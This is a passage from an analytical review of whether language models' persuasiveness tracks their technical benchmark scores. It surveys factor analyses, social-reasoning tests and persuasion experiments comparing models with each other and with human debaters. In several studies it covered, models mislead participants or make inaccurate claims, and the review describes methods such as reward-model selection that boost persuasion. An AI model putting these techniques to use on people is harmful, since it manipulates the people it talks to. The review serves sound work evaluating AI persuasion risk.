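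The second component, which was barely distinguishable from chance, separated models good at working as agents from those good at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models were at the agentic end, hence the joke in the title. Epoch AI uses this component to contrast two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and anything that raises it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and take separate work, but developers improve them all at once because customers want all of them.

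Benchmark scores would be roughly the same in the deep world and the contingent world. In the deep world, a model that is poor at hacking is also poor at persuasion because it lacks the one ability that both depend on. In the contingent world, developers can train persuasion separately, so the two skills go together only as long as they work on both. Epoch AI takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

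Epoch AI suggests testing this with a benchmark that measures something unusual. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) took a similar approach. It first analysed the scores of 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variation, with every benchmark's loading on it above 0.76. A benchmark that mainly measured a separate social skill should have had a low loading, and none of the ten had one.

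They then gave ten recent models three tests that psychologists use on people, covering abstract patterns, spatial search and adapting to a changed rule. The combined score correlated at 0.86 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, but the score on pattern puzzles presented as images correlated with that average at only 0.09. With only ten models, the exact figure means little, but the result shows why a strong general factor among familiar benchmarks is a poor guide to a new kind of test. Persuading a person is at least as different from taking a science exam as solving a picture puzzle is.

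### Tests of social reasoning

None of these tables includes a proper test of social reasoning, although many such tests exist. Some measure theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe and want. In the classic version, a character puts an object somewhere and leaves the room, someone else moves it, and the test-taker must say where the character will look for it. Early results suggested that models were close to human level at this. *CogToM* (2026), which has more than 8,000 questions of 46 kinds, notes that small changes to the stories later showed that the models were relying on shallow pattern matching.

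Other tests, such as EmoBench and EQ-Bench, measure whether a model understands emotions and how to manage them. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field that describes both, reports that GPT-4, already an old model, often matched or beat people at recognising emotions. *NICE* (2026) divides social intelligence into 34 facets. *SocialArena* (2026) includes in social intelligence the ability to persuade others by understanding what they believe and know, and criticises most existing tests for covering only one or a few such abilities.

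SoMBench, which *ZenGen* (2026) introduces, is among the broadest. It has 3,481 questions about 284 social situations, including negotiation, trust and deception. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score of the 20 models tested, 72.1%, and the small open model Qwen3-8B the worst, 42.7%. The ranking looks much like a ranking of general strength. Within the Qwen3 family, scores rise steadily with size:

| Model | Parameters | SoMBench score |
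|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 51.9% |

SoMBench would probably load fairly highly on the general factor if someone added it to one of the big tables of benchmark scores. This is the best reason in the benchmark data to expect some link between technical and social skill. The link is weaker for particular abilities. The best and worst models were 49 points apart on lie detection, compared with 29 points on the whole test. Models with similar totals also had different patterns of scores across negotiation, cooperation and trust.

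*ZenGen* also provides evidence that social skill can be trained separately. Its developers identified a model's weak points in social reasoning and trained it on those, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. Their 27-billion-parameter model had the highest average score on five social benchmarks among the models they compared. Scores on these tests therefore depend on what a developer chooses to train as well as on the model's size.

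A model with a high score might still not be persuasive. Children's results on theory-of-mind tests correlate with other signs of social development, which gives psychologists a reason to trust the tests. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) notes that no such evidence exists for language models, and calls it an open empirical question how well their scores carry over to interactions with real people. A model with a low score could also still persuade people, just as a standard fundraising letter raises money from strangers without any understanding of the person who opens it.

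### The missing column

The main objection to inferring anything about persuasion from the general factor is that loadings can be estimated only for benchmarks in the score table. Suppose hacking tests load 0.9 on the general factor. If persuasive effect also loads 0.9, the factor implies a correlation of 0.81 between hacking and persuasion, and failing at one is informative about the other. If persuasive effect loads 0.3, the implied correlation is 0.27, and failing at hacking gives very little information about persuasion. The results above are compatible with either loading, because none of these studies measured how far models changed real people's beliefs or behaviour.

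The factor explains 75% or 85% of the variation across the benchmarks that someone chose to include, so the high percentage doesn't help show that a model that fails technical tests cannot persuade people. An analyst could raise it by adding ten more science exams without learning anything new about persuasion.

Factor analysis also leaves out the overall level of each skill, because it rescales every column of scores to a mean of 0. The two-threshold model depends on that level. If every language model became 10 points more persuasive, all the loadings would stay the same.

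Analysts can recover models' level relative to humans by adding people to the table of scores as extra test-takers. A September 2026 extension of Epoch AI's index does this. It measures four skills instead of one because people and models find different things hard. It puts the best models above every human group on scientific knowledge, roughly level with skilled generalists on agentic work, and below experts on abstract puzzles. The fourth skill is older question-answering. A model's level relative to humans can therefore vary widely between skills, but the index doesn't include a social skill. Its table is also 94% empty because few models have taken most of the tests.

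A test can also be too hard to distinguish between models. In Ilić's data, models averaged 31% in college mathematics, where guessing gives 25%, so luck probably explains part of that exam's low loading. In the extreme case, every small model scores zero on a hacking exercise, and its scores cannot show which of them are more persuasive.

### Other reasons for scores to rise together

Even for the benchmarks in the tables, a general factor need not mean that models have one general ability. Spearman's pupils were separate people, but many models are modified copies of a few originals, so they provide much less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would. Ilić lists 25 models drawn at random from the 1,232, and at least three are versions of Meta's Llama 2.

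As Krakauer points out, improvement over time also produces high correlations in any table that covers several years, because early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything. The quality of cars and the quality of telephones would correlate across the twentieth century for the same reason. Removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. The lower figure is more relevant to an evaluator comparing models of similar size.

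In Krakauer's own analysis of four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the fall may be due to chance. In August 2026, *One Capability or Many?* reported a figure of 79.4% from different benchmarks, which does not suggest that the general factor is disappearing.

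A shared format can also inflate correlations. All of Kearns's tasks are multiple choice, so a model that handles this format well scores higher on all of them. Format can matter a lot, as in SoMBench, where the 20 models averaged 94% on questions with one correct option and 56% on those with several. Persuasion has no answer options, so skill with multiple-choice questions would not help with it.

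Leaked test questions are another problem, because many benchmarks are public and a model may have seen the answers during training. If newer models have seen more answers from every benchmark, their scores rise together for a reason unrelated to ability. If only one benchmark has leaked, its correlation with the others falls. Developers also use well-known benchmarks to decide what to improve. An experiment with new participants has no answer key to leak, so leaked answers would not add to its correlation with benchmark scores.

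#### Human tests given to models

The questionnaires that psychologists use to measure personality or social skill in people may not fill the gap. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) explains why a language model's scores on them may be meaningless. Psychologists establish a test's loadings on a particular population, such as English-speaking adults, and the same loadings may not hold for language models. The trait itself may not exist in a model in the form it takes in people, whose bodies and social lives shape it.

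Results on questionnaires support this worry. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) analyzed 50 models' answers to 45 human questionnaires and found that one component accounted for 47.1% of the differences between the models. In exam results, a component that large would look like a general factor. But Meyer and Garcia (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality and risk tests to 56 models and found that 81–90% of the differences between models came from a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to choose a particular option, regardless of the question's content. In people the figure was 9–16%.

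This bias affects exams with correct answers less, because a model that always chooses option A scores no better than guessing if the correct answers are evenly spread. So the finding does not refute the general factor found in technical benchmarks. But it does mean that a questionnaire on empathy or assertiveness, for example, is a bad substitute for measuring how a model affects the people it talks to.

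### A table that would settle the question

The right table would give every model at least three kinds of scores: technical tests, tests of social reasoning, and persuasive effects measured on people in randomised experiments. It would need several measures of persuasion, because results on a single political issue might only reflect how much each model knows about that issue. These could include how much people's opinions change, what their opinions are a month later, and whether they take an action that requires some sacrifice, such as donating. All models would need the same instructions and similar participants.

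Such measurements are noisy, and noise makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If the technical scores are precise, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + E))

where V is the real variance in persuasive effect between models and E is the variance due to sampling error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the models' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that people's final ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for their first ratings. With 100 people per model, the sampling error also has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a true correlation of 0.9 would appear as 0.64. A reader might wrongly conclude that persuasion and technical skill had come apart. With 400 people per model, the correlation would appear as 0.80, but testing 50 models on one issue would then take 20,000 participants plus a control group.

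The table's rows should include small and open models as well as the strongest ones, with each model's family, size and release date, so that analysts can check whether the correlation holds among similar models. Ordinary people and experts should also take the technical tests and try to persuade the same kinds of participants, to show how models compare with humans on both. The table should also include several copies of one open model, some trained on persuasion and others on technical tasks, to test whether the two skills can be trained separately.

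## Experiments comparing the persuasiveness of many models

The closest available evidence comes from experiments in which many models argue for the same positions and researchers measure the effect on people. The researchers seldom gave the models technical tests, but they usually knew or could estimate each model's size. Size is a fair proxy for general capability because larger models score higher on most benchmarks.

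### Model size and single messages

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. Twenty-two were open models with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the strongest commercial models of the time. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained every open model on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, which were not chosen to teach persuasion. In spring 2024, 25,982 American adults read either one of these arguments or nothing, then rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100.

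A model of average size moved readers by 5.8 points. Larger models did better, but the effect rose only with the logarithm of size:

difference in effect = 1.26 × ln(larger size / smaller size)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds about 0.9 points, whether the model grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 100 to 200 billion. In direct comparisons, neither commercial model was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Performance on some other tasks also rises with the logarithm of size, so this curve does not distinguish persuasion from technical skill.

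Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models did better. They gave each message one point for mostly correct English, one for staying on topic and one for arguing the assigned side. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer were entirely unpersuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3 points. Message length, readability and the use of moral or emotional language did not reliably predict persuasiveness. Model size no longer predicted it once the analysis accounted for the three-point score.

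The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they warn that some unmeasured difference between models could explain the pattern. The score also has a maximum of 3, so a dull but coherent argument can score as high as a brilliant one. Still, the result suggests that a model needs very little general ability to write a persuasive short message. It has to write readable English about the right subject and consistently argue for the assigned side. If so, in the two-threshold model, the persuasion threshold for short messages is far below the technical one, and a high correlation between the skills would do little to support the inability argument.

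The experiment also included ten messages written by human researchers, chosen because an earlier study had found them persuasive. No model did significantly better than these messages, but several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well. A 7-billion-parameter model of early 2024 would have been far worse than a human professional at breaking into a company's network, so models of this size were clearly closer to human level at writing short political messages that persuade than at hacking.

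### Scale in conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues noted that a 200-word message might be too short to show how persuasive a large model can be. Their next study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), used conversations instead. It tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants exchanged up to ten turns with a model, and the average conversation lasted nine minutes. GPT-4o shifted people's views 41% more in conversation than with a written message, and between 36% and 42% of its effect remained a month later.

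Scale here means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in a model's initial training. The open models ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Llama 3 405B, which took about 5,000 times as much compute. Each of these models received the same further training on 100,000 ordinary conversations, so differences in post-training could not explain the results. Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with an extra 1.8 points of persuasive effect (95% interval 1.42 to 2.25), which amounts to nearly 7 points over the whole 5,000-fold range.

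So scale matters a good deal among small and medium models, which are also the most likely to fail technical tests. Among models that large companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain was 0.3 points for ten times the compute, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, which includes both no effect and the full effect estimated for the open models. Compute explained little of the difference in persuasiveness among the strongest models, as four models from the last of the study's three experiments show. The compute figures are outside estimates.

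| Model | Training compute relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |

The two versions of GPT-4o are the same size but differ in their post-training. In a direct comparison, the gap between them was 3.5 points, slightly more than the averages in the table imply. Based on the study's overall trend, a developer would need more than 100 times the compute to get the same gain by scaling up. The gap is also about as large as the one between ordinary people and elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments, although the two studies differ too much for an exact comparison.

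This is strong evidence that post-training affects persuasion, but weaker evidence that a developer can make a model more persuasive without also improving its technical skill. OpenAI may have improved the newer GPT-4o's coding or reasoning in the same update, and the researchers didn't test either.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods of making models more persuasive. In the first, they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the second, they trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much a person would change their mind. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive.

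Imitation added 0.3 points, an effect indistinguishable from zero. Selection, in which a reward model chose among a model's drafts, added 2.3 points on average to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B. The 8B model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which took around 50 times as much compute to train. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts were too similar for the reward model's choice to make much difference.

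Selection does not change the persuading model's parameters, so Llama 3.1 8B would do equally well on a hacking exercise before and after selection was introduced. In that sense, the experiment shows persuasion improving with no change in technical skill.

However, the reward model that chose between the small model's drafts was a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model, which makes the match with GPT-4o less surprising. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could train and run highly persuasive systems this way. They may well be right, but such people would also need a scoring model, and the study did not show that a small one works. Imitation, the only method that changed the small model's parameters to make it persuasive, failed.

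An argument that a model cannot persuade people has to cover additions to the model, such as a reward model. Even a persuasion test on people would underestimate how persuasive Llama 3.1 8B can be if the evaluator left out the reward model.

Small persuasive systems also predate current chatbots. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes 2022 work in which Mishra and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train systems of no more than 500 million parameters, rewarding persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and avoiding repetition. A version with an additional model that added emotion to the replies reached a donation rate of 67%. That figure is hard to judge without knowing how many people would have donated after a plain request.

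### Facts, instructions and accuracy

In the *Science* study, the researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling the models simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an average effect of 8.3 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, which was 27% more and the largest effect of the eight instructions they tried. Some techniques with a good reputation among campaigners did worse than the plain instruction, including deep canvassing (drawing out a person's views at length before arguing) and moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of values the listener already holds).

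Information about the listener made the models only slightly more persuasive. In some conditions the model was given the person's starting opinion and their reasons for it, and the most detailed versions also included their age, education, party and other details. This personalisation added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1. Persuading people in these conversations apparently required little insight into the particular person, so a low score on a theory-of-mind test would be a poor reason to think a model unpersuasive.

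The number of factual claims a model made, whether or not they were true, best predicted its persuasive effect. Across the eight instructions, the effect was 0.3 points larger for each additional claim. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation between all the study's conditions, and 75% among the commercial models. The same pattern appeared again in the 2026 experiments with human persuaders.

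The reward model's results make it doubtful that persuasion is simply a matter of knowing many facts, so an exam in biology or economics may not be a reasonable guide to it. Selection raised the number of claims by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would explain about 0.35 of the 2.3 points gained. This assumes that a claim has the same effect in both settings, but even if the effect were twice as large, most of the gain would have to come from something else in the replies.

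Persuading these listeners also differed from passing an exam because it did not require accurate claims. Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it became more persuasive, but its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In one of the experiments, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, roughly the same share as for Llama 3.1 8B. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which is over two years older than GPT-4.5. Selection by the reward model lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, while training on successful conversations raised it by 4.9 points and did not change persuasiveness.

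Inaccuracy does not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one version of Llama 3.1 405B to make information up, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model adding more and more claims eventually runs out of reliable ones. The 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive fit this explanation. The models made 22 claims in each, and nearly 30% were inaccurate. These conversations moved people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

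The fact-heavy instruction does not always make models more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested the same instruction on four newer models and found no overall benefit. In August 2025, 12,988 people watched a campaign video, talked to a chatbot or did neither, and the study compared the share in each group who supported the chatbot's position. With the instruction, the estimated effects of Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4 rose slightly, though these increases were uncertain, while GPT-4.1's effect fell from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points. An evaluator who tried only one instruction could therefore rank these models in the wrong order.

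### Scoring persuasion without human listeners

Experiments on this scale are expensive, and several groups have tried to measure persuasion automatically. Large models generally show a bigger advantage in these automatic tests than in experiments on people.

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called PersuasionBench from companies' posts on Twitter. They collected 180 million posts and found about 1.6 million pairs in which the same account made much the same point twice within 45 days and one version got many more likes. In some tasks the model predicts which version got more likes, and in others it rewrites the less popular one. The researchers scored the rewrites by their similarity to the more popular post, and also used AI and human judges.

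Larger models did better on PersuasionBench, but targeted training let a small model outperform models 13 to 100 times its size, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The skill also carried over from posts to websites and debates. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that laws targeting models by their training compute will miss some persuasive ones. However, likes don't measure persuasion directly, because people can like a company's post for its humor or a discount without changing any belief.

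Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used AI models as the listeners. They took their framework from Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory that studies how someone can influence a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a used car is sound, and will buy only if the chance is at least 50%. The seller commits to an inspection that passes every sound car and three in seven faulty ones. The share of cars that pass is then

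0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

Half of the cars that pass are sound, which is just enough for the buyer to buy every one of them, even knowing exactly how the inspection works. The seller makes a sale 60% of the time, compared with 30% if the inspection were perfectly accurate and never if there were no inspection.

In Cheng and You's experiment, one model argued for a claim on a controversial topic, and another gave its opinion on a seven-point scale before and after. Over three rounds of argument with Llama 3.1 8B as the listener, DeepSeek-R1 moved the listener's opinion 1.27 points toward the claim, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.04, GPT-4o 0.62 and Qwen2.5-7B only 0.23. Cheng and You conclude that larger models are more persuasive. But Llama 3.3 70B moved the listener's opinion 0.44 points, barely more than the 0.42 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from the same family with about a ninth as many parameters.

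They also trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, by reinforcement learning, with a reward for moving the listener. Unlike selection by a reward model, this changed the small model's own parameters. The gains over three rounds depended heavily on who was listening:

| Listener | Llama 3.2 3B before training | Llama 3.2 3B after training | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.21 | 0.38 | 1.27 |
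| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.81 |

DeepSeek-R1 appears more than three times as persuasive as the trained small model when Llama is the listener, but only 8% more persuasive when Mistral is. The ranking of all the large and small models used Llama, the listener for which the large model's advantage was greatest. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model also shifted Mistral more than DeepSeek-R1 shifted Llama, so these results depend at least as much on the listener as on the persuader.

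The use of an AI listener probably explains much of the disagreement with the experiments on people. An AI listener may be swayed by an intricate argument that a person would skim, and Cheng and You cite earlier work in which models' ratings of persuasiveness matched human judgements poorly. The 45 people they asked to check 149 of the conversations found the listener's changes of opinion broadly reasonable, but judging whether someone else's change of opinion makes sense is different from being persuaded oneself. DeepSeek-R1 also reasons before answering and has had very different post-training from the small models, so its lead cannot be attributed to size.

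Both the automatic studies and the experiments on people show that training for persuasion can make up for a large difference in model size. The automatic studies also show this when the training changes a small model's own parameters. So far, the evidence that persuasion can be trained separately in this stronger sense comes more from likes and AI listeners than from people's opinions.

### Persuasive effects beside technical scores

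Chen and colleagues tested models with well-known technical results, which allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of skill. Their August 2025 experiment covered two issues, and the figures below are increases in the share of people who took the chatbot's side:

| Model | Immigration (percentage points) | Minimum wage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
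| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |

xAI had reported a score of 50.7% for Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many fields. That was about double the 24.9% of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. Grok 4 was nevertheless no more persuasive than GPT-4.1. In a second experiment in November 2025, with 6,157 people, it faced the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5. Taking the two experiments together, the Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

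The comparison looks different for coding and work as an agent, the skills closest to hacking. Anthropic presented Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most persuasive model, as the best model for both. With so few models, the correlation can look high or low depending on the benchmark chosen. The differences in persuasion are also small compared with the standard errors, which are 1.1 to 1.4 points for each figure in the table. A developer's best exam score may come from a more powerful set-up than the chatbot that participants talked to.

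Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that all four chatbots were more persuasive than campaign advertisements, whereas an earlier experiment in a similar setting found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and advertisements. The improvement seems real, but its cause is less certain, because developers changed their post-training as well as their models' general ability between the two experiments.

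It is hard to say how fast language models have become more persuasive, because each experiment uses its own issues, participants and measure of success. There is no series of comparable scores like the one for FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics, on which the best score rose from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers AI's persuasive abilities much less well understood than its abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics.

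AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) compares 35 models, released over more than two years from 2024 to 2026, in a conversational guessing game. The game tests how well a model can work something out from a conversation. That skill could help a fraudster, but it is different from changing someone's mind, and the personalisation results suggest that the two may have little to do with each other, at least in political argument. Comparing models by release date also cannot separate social skill from everything else that improved over the same period.

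The weaker models matter most for the inability argument, and the *Science* study gives the most useful figures on them. Before any training for persuasion, Llama 3.1 8B moved people by about 6 points, while the commercial models in the table of training compute moved them by 8.6 to 11.8. An evaluator would have been right to guess from Llama's poor technical scores that it would be less persuasive than those models. But it still had between half and 70% of their effect, whereas an 8-billion-parameter model falls much further behind in a hacking exercise.

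## Experiments comparing AI with human persuaders

Comparing models with each other shows which is more persuasive, but not whether any of them persuades as well as a person does. To find that out, researchers have humans and models try to persuade similar listeners. Comparing the results with the models' scores on technical tests can show whether a model can be good at one skill and poor at the other.

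When models reached human level depends on which humans they are compared with. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, seems to have come close to human writers of short messages. By spring 2025 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten paid amateurs in conversation, and around the end of that year AI systems beat some of the best competitive debaters in the world.

### Parity on average

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies that set language models directly against human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants, mostly American, and tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because they measured persuasion on different scales, the researchers converted each result into a common unit called Hedges' g. Apart from a small correction for sample size, it is

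g = (average result with AI − average result with humans) / standard deviation of the results

The average g was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so any average difference between AI and human persuaders was small. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.02 means AI was 0.4 points ahead, and the interval runs from 1 point behind to nearly 2 points ahead.

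The individual results varied a lot, and sampling error explains only about a quarter of that variation. Some of the studies used single messages about vaccines and others used live political arguments, so an average across them does not describe any particular situation well. Hölbling and colleagues found that none of the model, the topic or the format clearly explained the variation on its own. When they analyzed all three together, conversation was far more persuasive than single messages. But in the same analysis, the GPT-3 family also came out more persuasive than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. The analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results, and the researchers warn that it may have fitted noise.

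The older models are the most relevant to the inability argument. The earliest studies tended to find AI somewhat less persuasive than humans, but overall the GPT-3 family did not do significantly worse against humans than the GPT-4 family did. GPT-3 appeared before developers were testing whether language models could use a command line to break into computer systems. Its results are an early sign that a model's level of persuasive ability can differ from its level of technical ability, though only for short messages, where the persuader never has to answer an objection.

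### Claude 3.5 Sonnet against paid amateurs

One of the seven studies, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), paid its human persuaders for success and had them lie as well as tell the truth. In it, 888 people took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. Some took it alone, while others exchanged messages with a persuader, either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version).

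Each question had two answers and concerned trivia, a common illusion or a forecast. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for. The quiz takers knew their partner might be a human or an AI and might not be helpful.

Quiz takers chose Claude's assigned answer 67.5% of the time and the human persuaders' 59.9% of the time. These figures include people who would have chosen that answer anyway, so the effect on accuracy is easier to interpret:

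| Quiz takers | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% |

Claude's misleading arguments lowered people's accuracy by 15 points, compared with 8 points for human persuaders. Still, most people who heard Claude argue for a wrong answer gave the right one.

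Claude's advantage also shrank during the quiz. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans and lost about a point with each question, while the humans' success stayed level. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's argument followed Claude less often afterwards. Those who caught a human misleading them showed no such change. This matters for long deceptions, which give the target many chances to notice that something is wrong.

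Part of Claude's lead probably came from knowledge. The rules banned web searches, so human persuaders who knew nothing about a question had little to say. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. Liu and colleagues suggest that expressing conviction also helped, because Claude used more words like "completely" and "totally", which were associated with greater success. But DeepSeek v3, the model in their follow-up experiment, used such words even more often and was less persuasive than Claude.

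DeepSeek v3 did not significantly outperform human persuaders overall, although it did when arguing for wrong answers. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment. That comparison calls for caution, but two strong models released at about the same time seem to have performed noticeably differently relative to the same people.

#### The missing technical half

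Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat humans at persuasion, but they did not test it on hacking, biology or autonomy. Their experiment alone therefore can't show whether the model was strong at persuasion while weak at technical work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still looks like a good model for testing this, because it beat humans at persuasion before models had become strong at technical work.

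The technical comparison would need to use the same kind of people as the persuasion experiments. The human persuaders were ordinary members of the public recruited online, and most such people could not solve even a beginner's hacking exercise. A model that solved a handful would outperform this group at both hacking and persuasion, so the two skills would not be decoupled relative to them, even if its hacking results looked poor to a security professional.

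Comparing Claude with amateurs at persuasion and professionals at hacking would therefore mislead. A useful comparison needs experts on both sides.

### Debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues used expert persuaders in their 2026 experiments, which linked persuasion to the number of factual claims. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in Britain between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, people discussed one of ten British policy proposals by text, without knowing whether their partner was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

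The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders and motivate them. Besides recruiting 132 ordinary people, they held a four-round tournament in which 1,154 others competed to persuade strangers, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policies they would argue for and did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters and the tournament winners could earn prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

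The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments, and even the best was 4 points below the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

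Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. Over two four-hour sessions, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the improvement was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The AI remained 4.1 points ahead.

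### What the tie at human speed means

The AI lost its lead only in the condition where the researchers held its replies close to the debaters' length and speed. Debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, whereas the AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. With its replies limited, the AI's effect fell by 4.2 points, and the estimated difference between it and the coached debaters was 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

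This suggests that AI's advantage over experts comes from how much information it can deliver, not from a separate skill at dealing with people. The listeners' ratings fit that explanation. When the AI had to write short, slow messages, listeners' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well they felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by about half as much.

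The human persuaders' choice of tactics is also consistent with this. In 71% of their conversations, they reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Humans may have been more persuasive per claim than AI. Coaching raised the number of factual claims that debaters made per conversation by 1.6, or 54%, which implies that they made about three before coaching and between four and five after it. The slowed-down AI made about 12 but was only about as persuasive as the humans. In an analysis that adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, although the interval just included zero.

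However, even without its advantage in speed and length, the AI performed at an expert level. It was as persuasive as the coached debaters, the best human group in the study, so only its lead over them depended on volume. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered. An AI with the usual pauses but long replies might have kept most of its advantage, or a debater with prepared text might have narrowed it. Human persuaders could not paste prepared text because the researchers had disabled copying and pasting to prevent the use of AI-written replies, and they could not start typing until their partner had answered.

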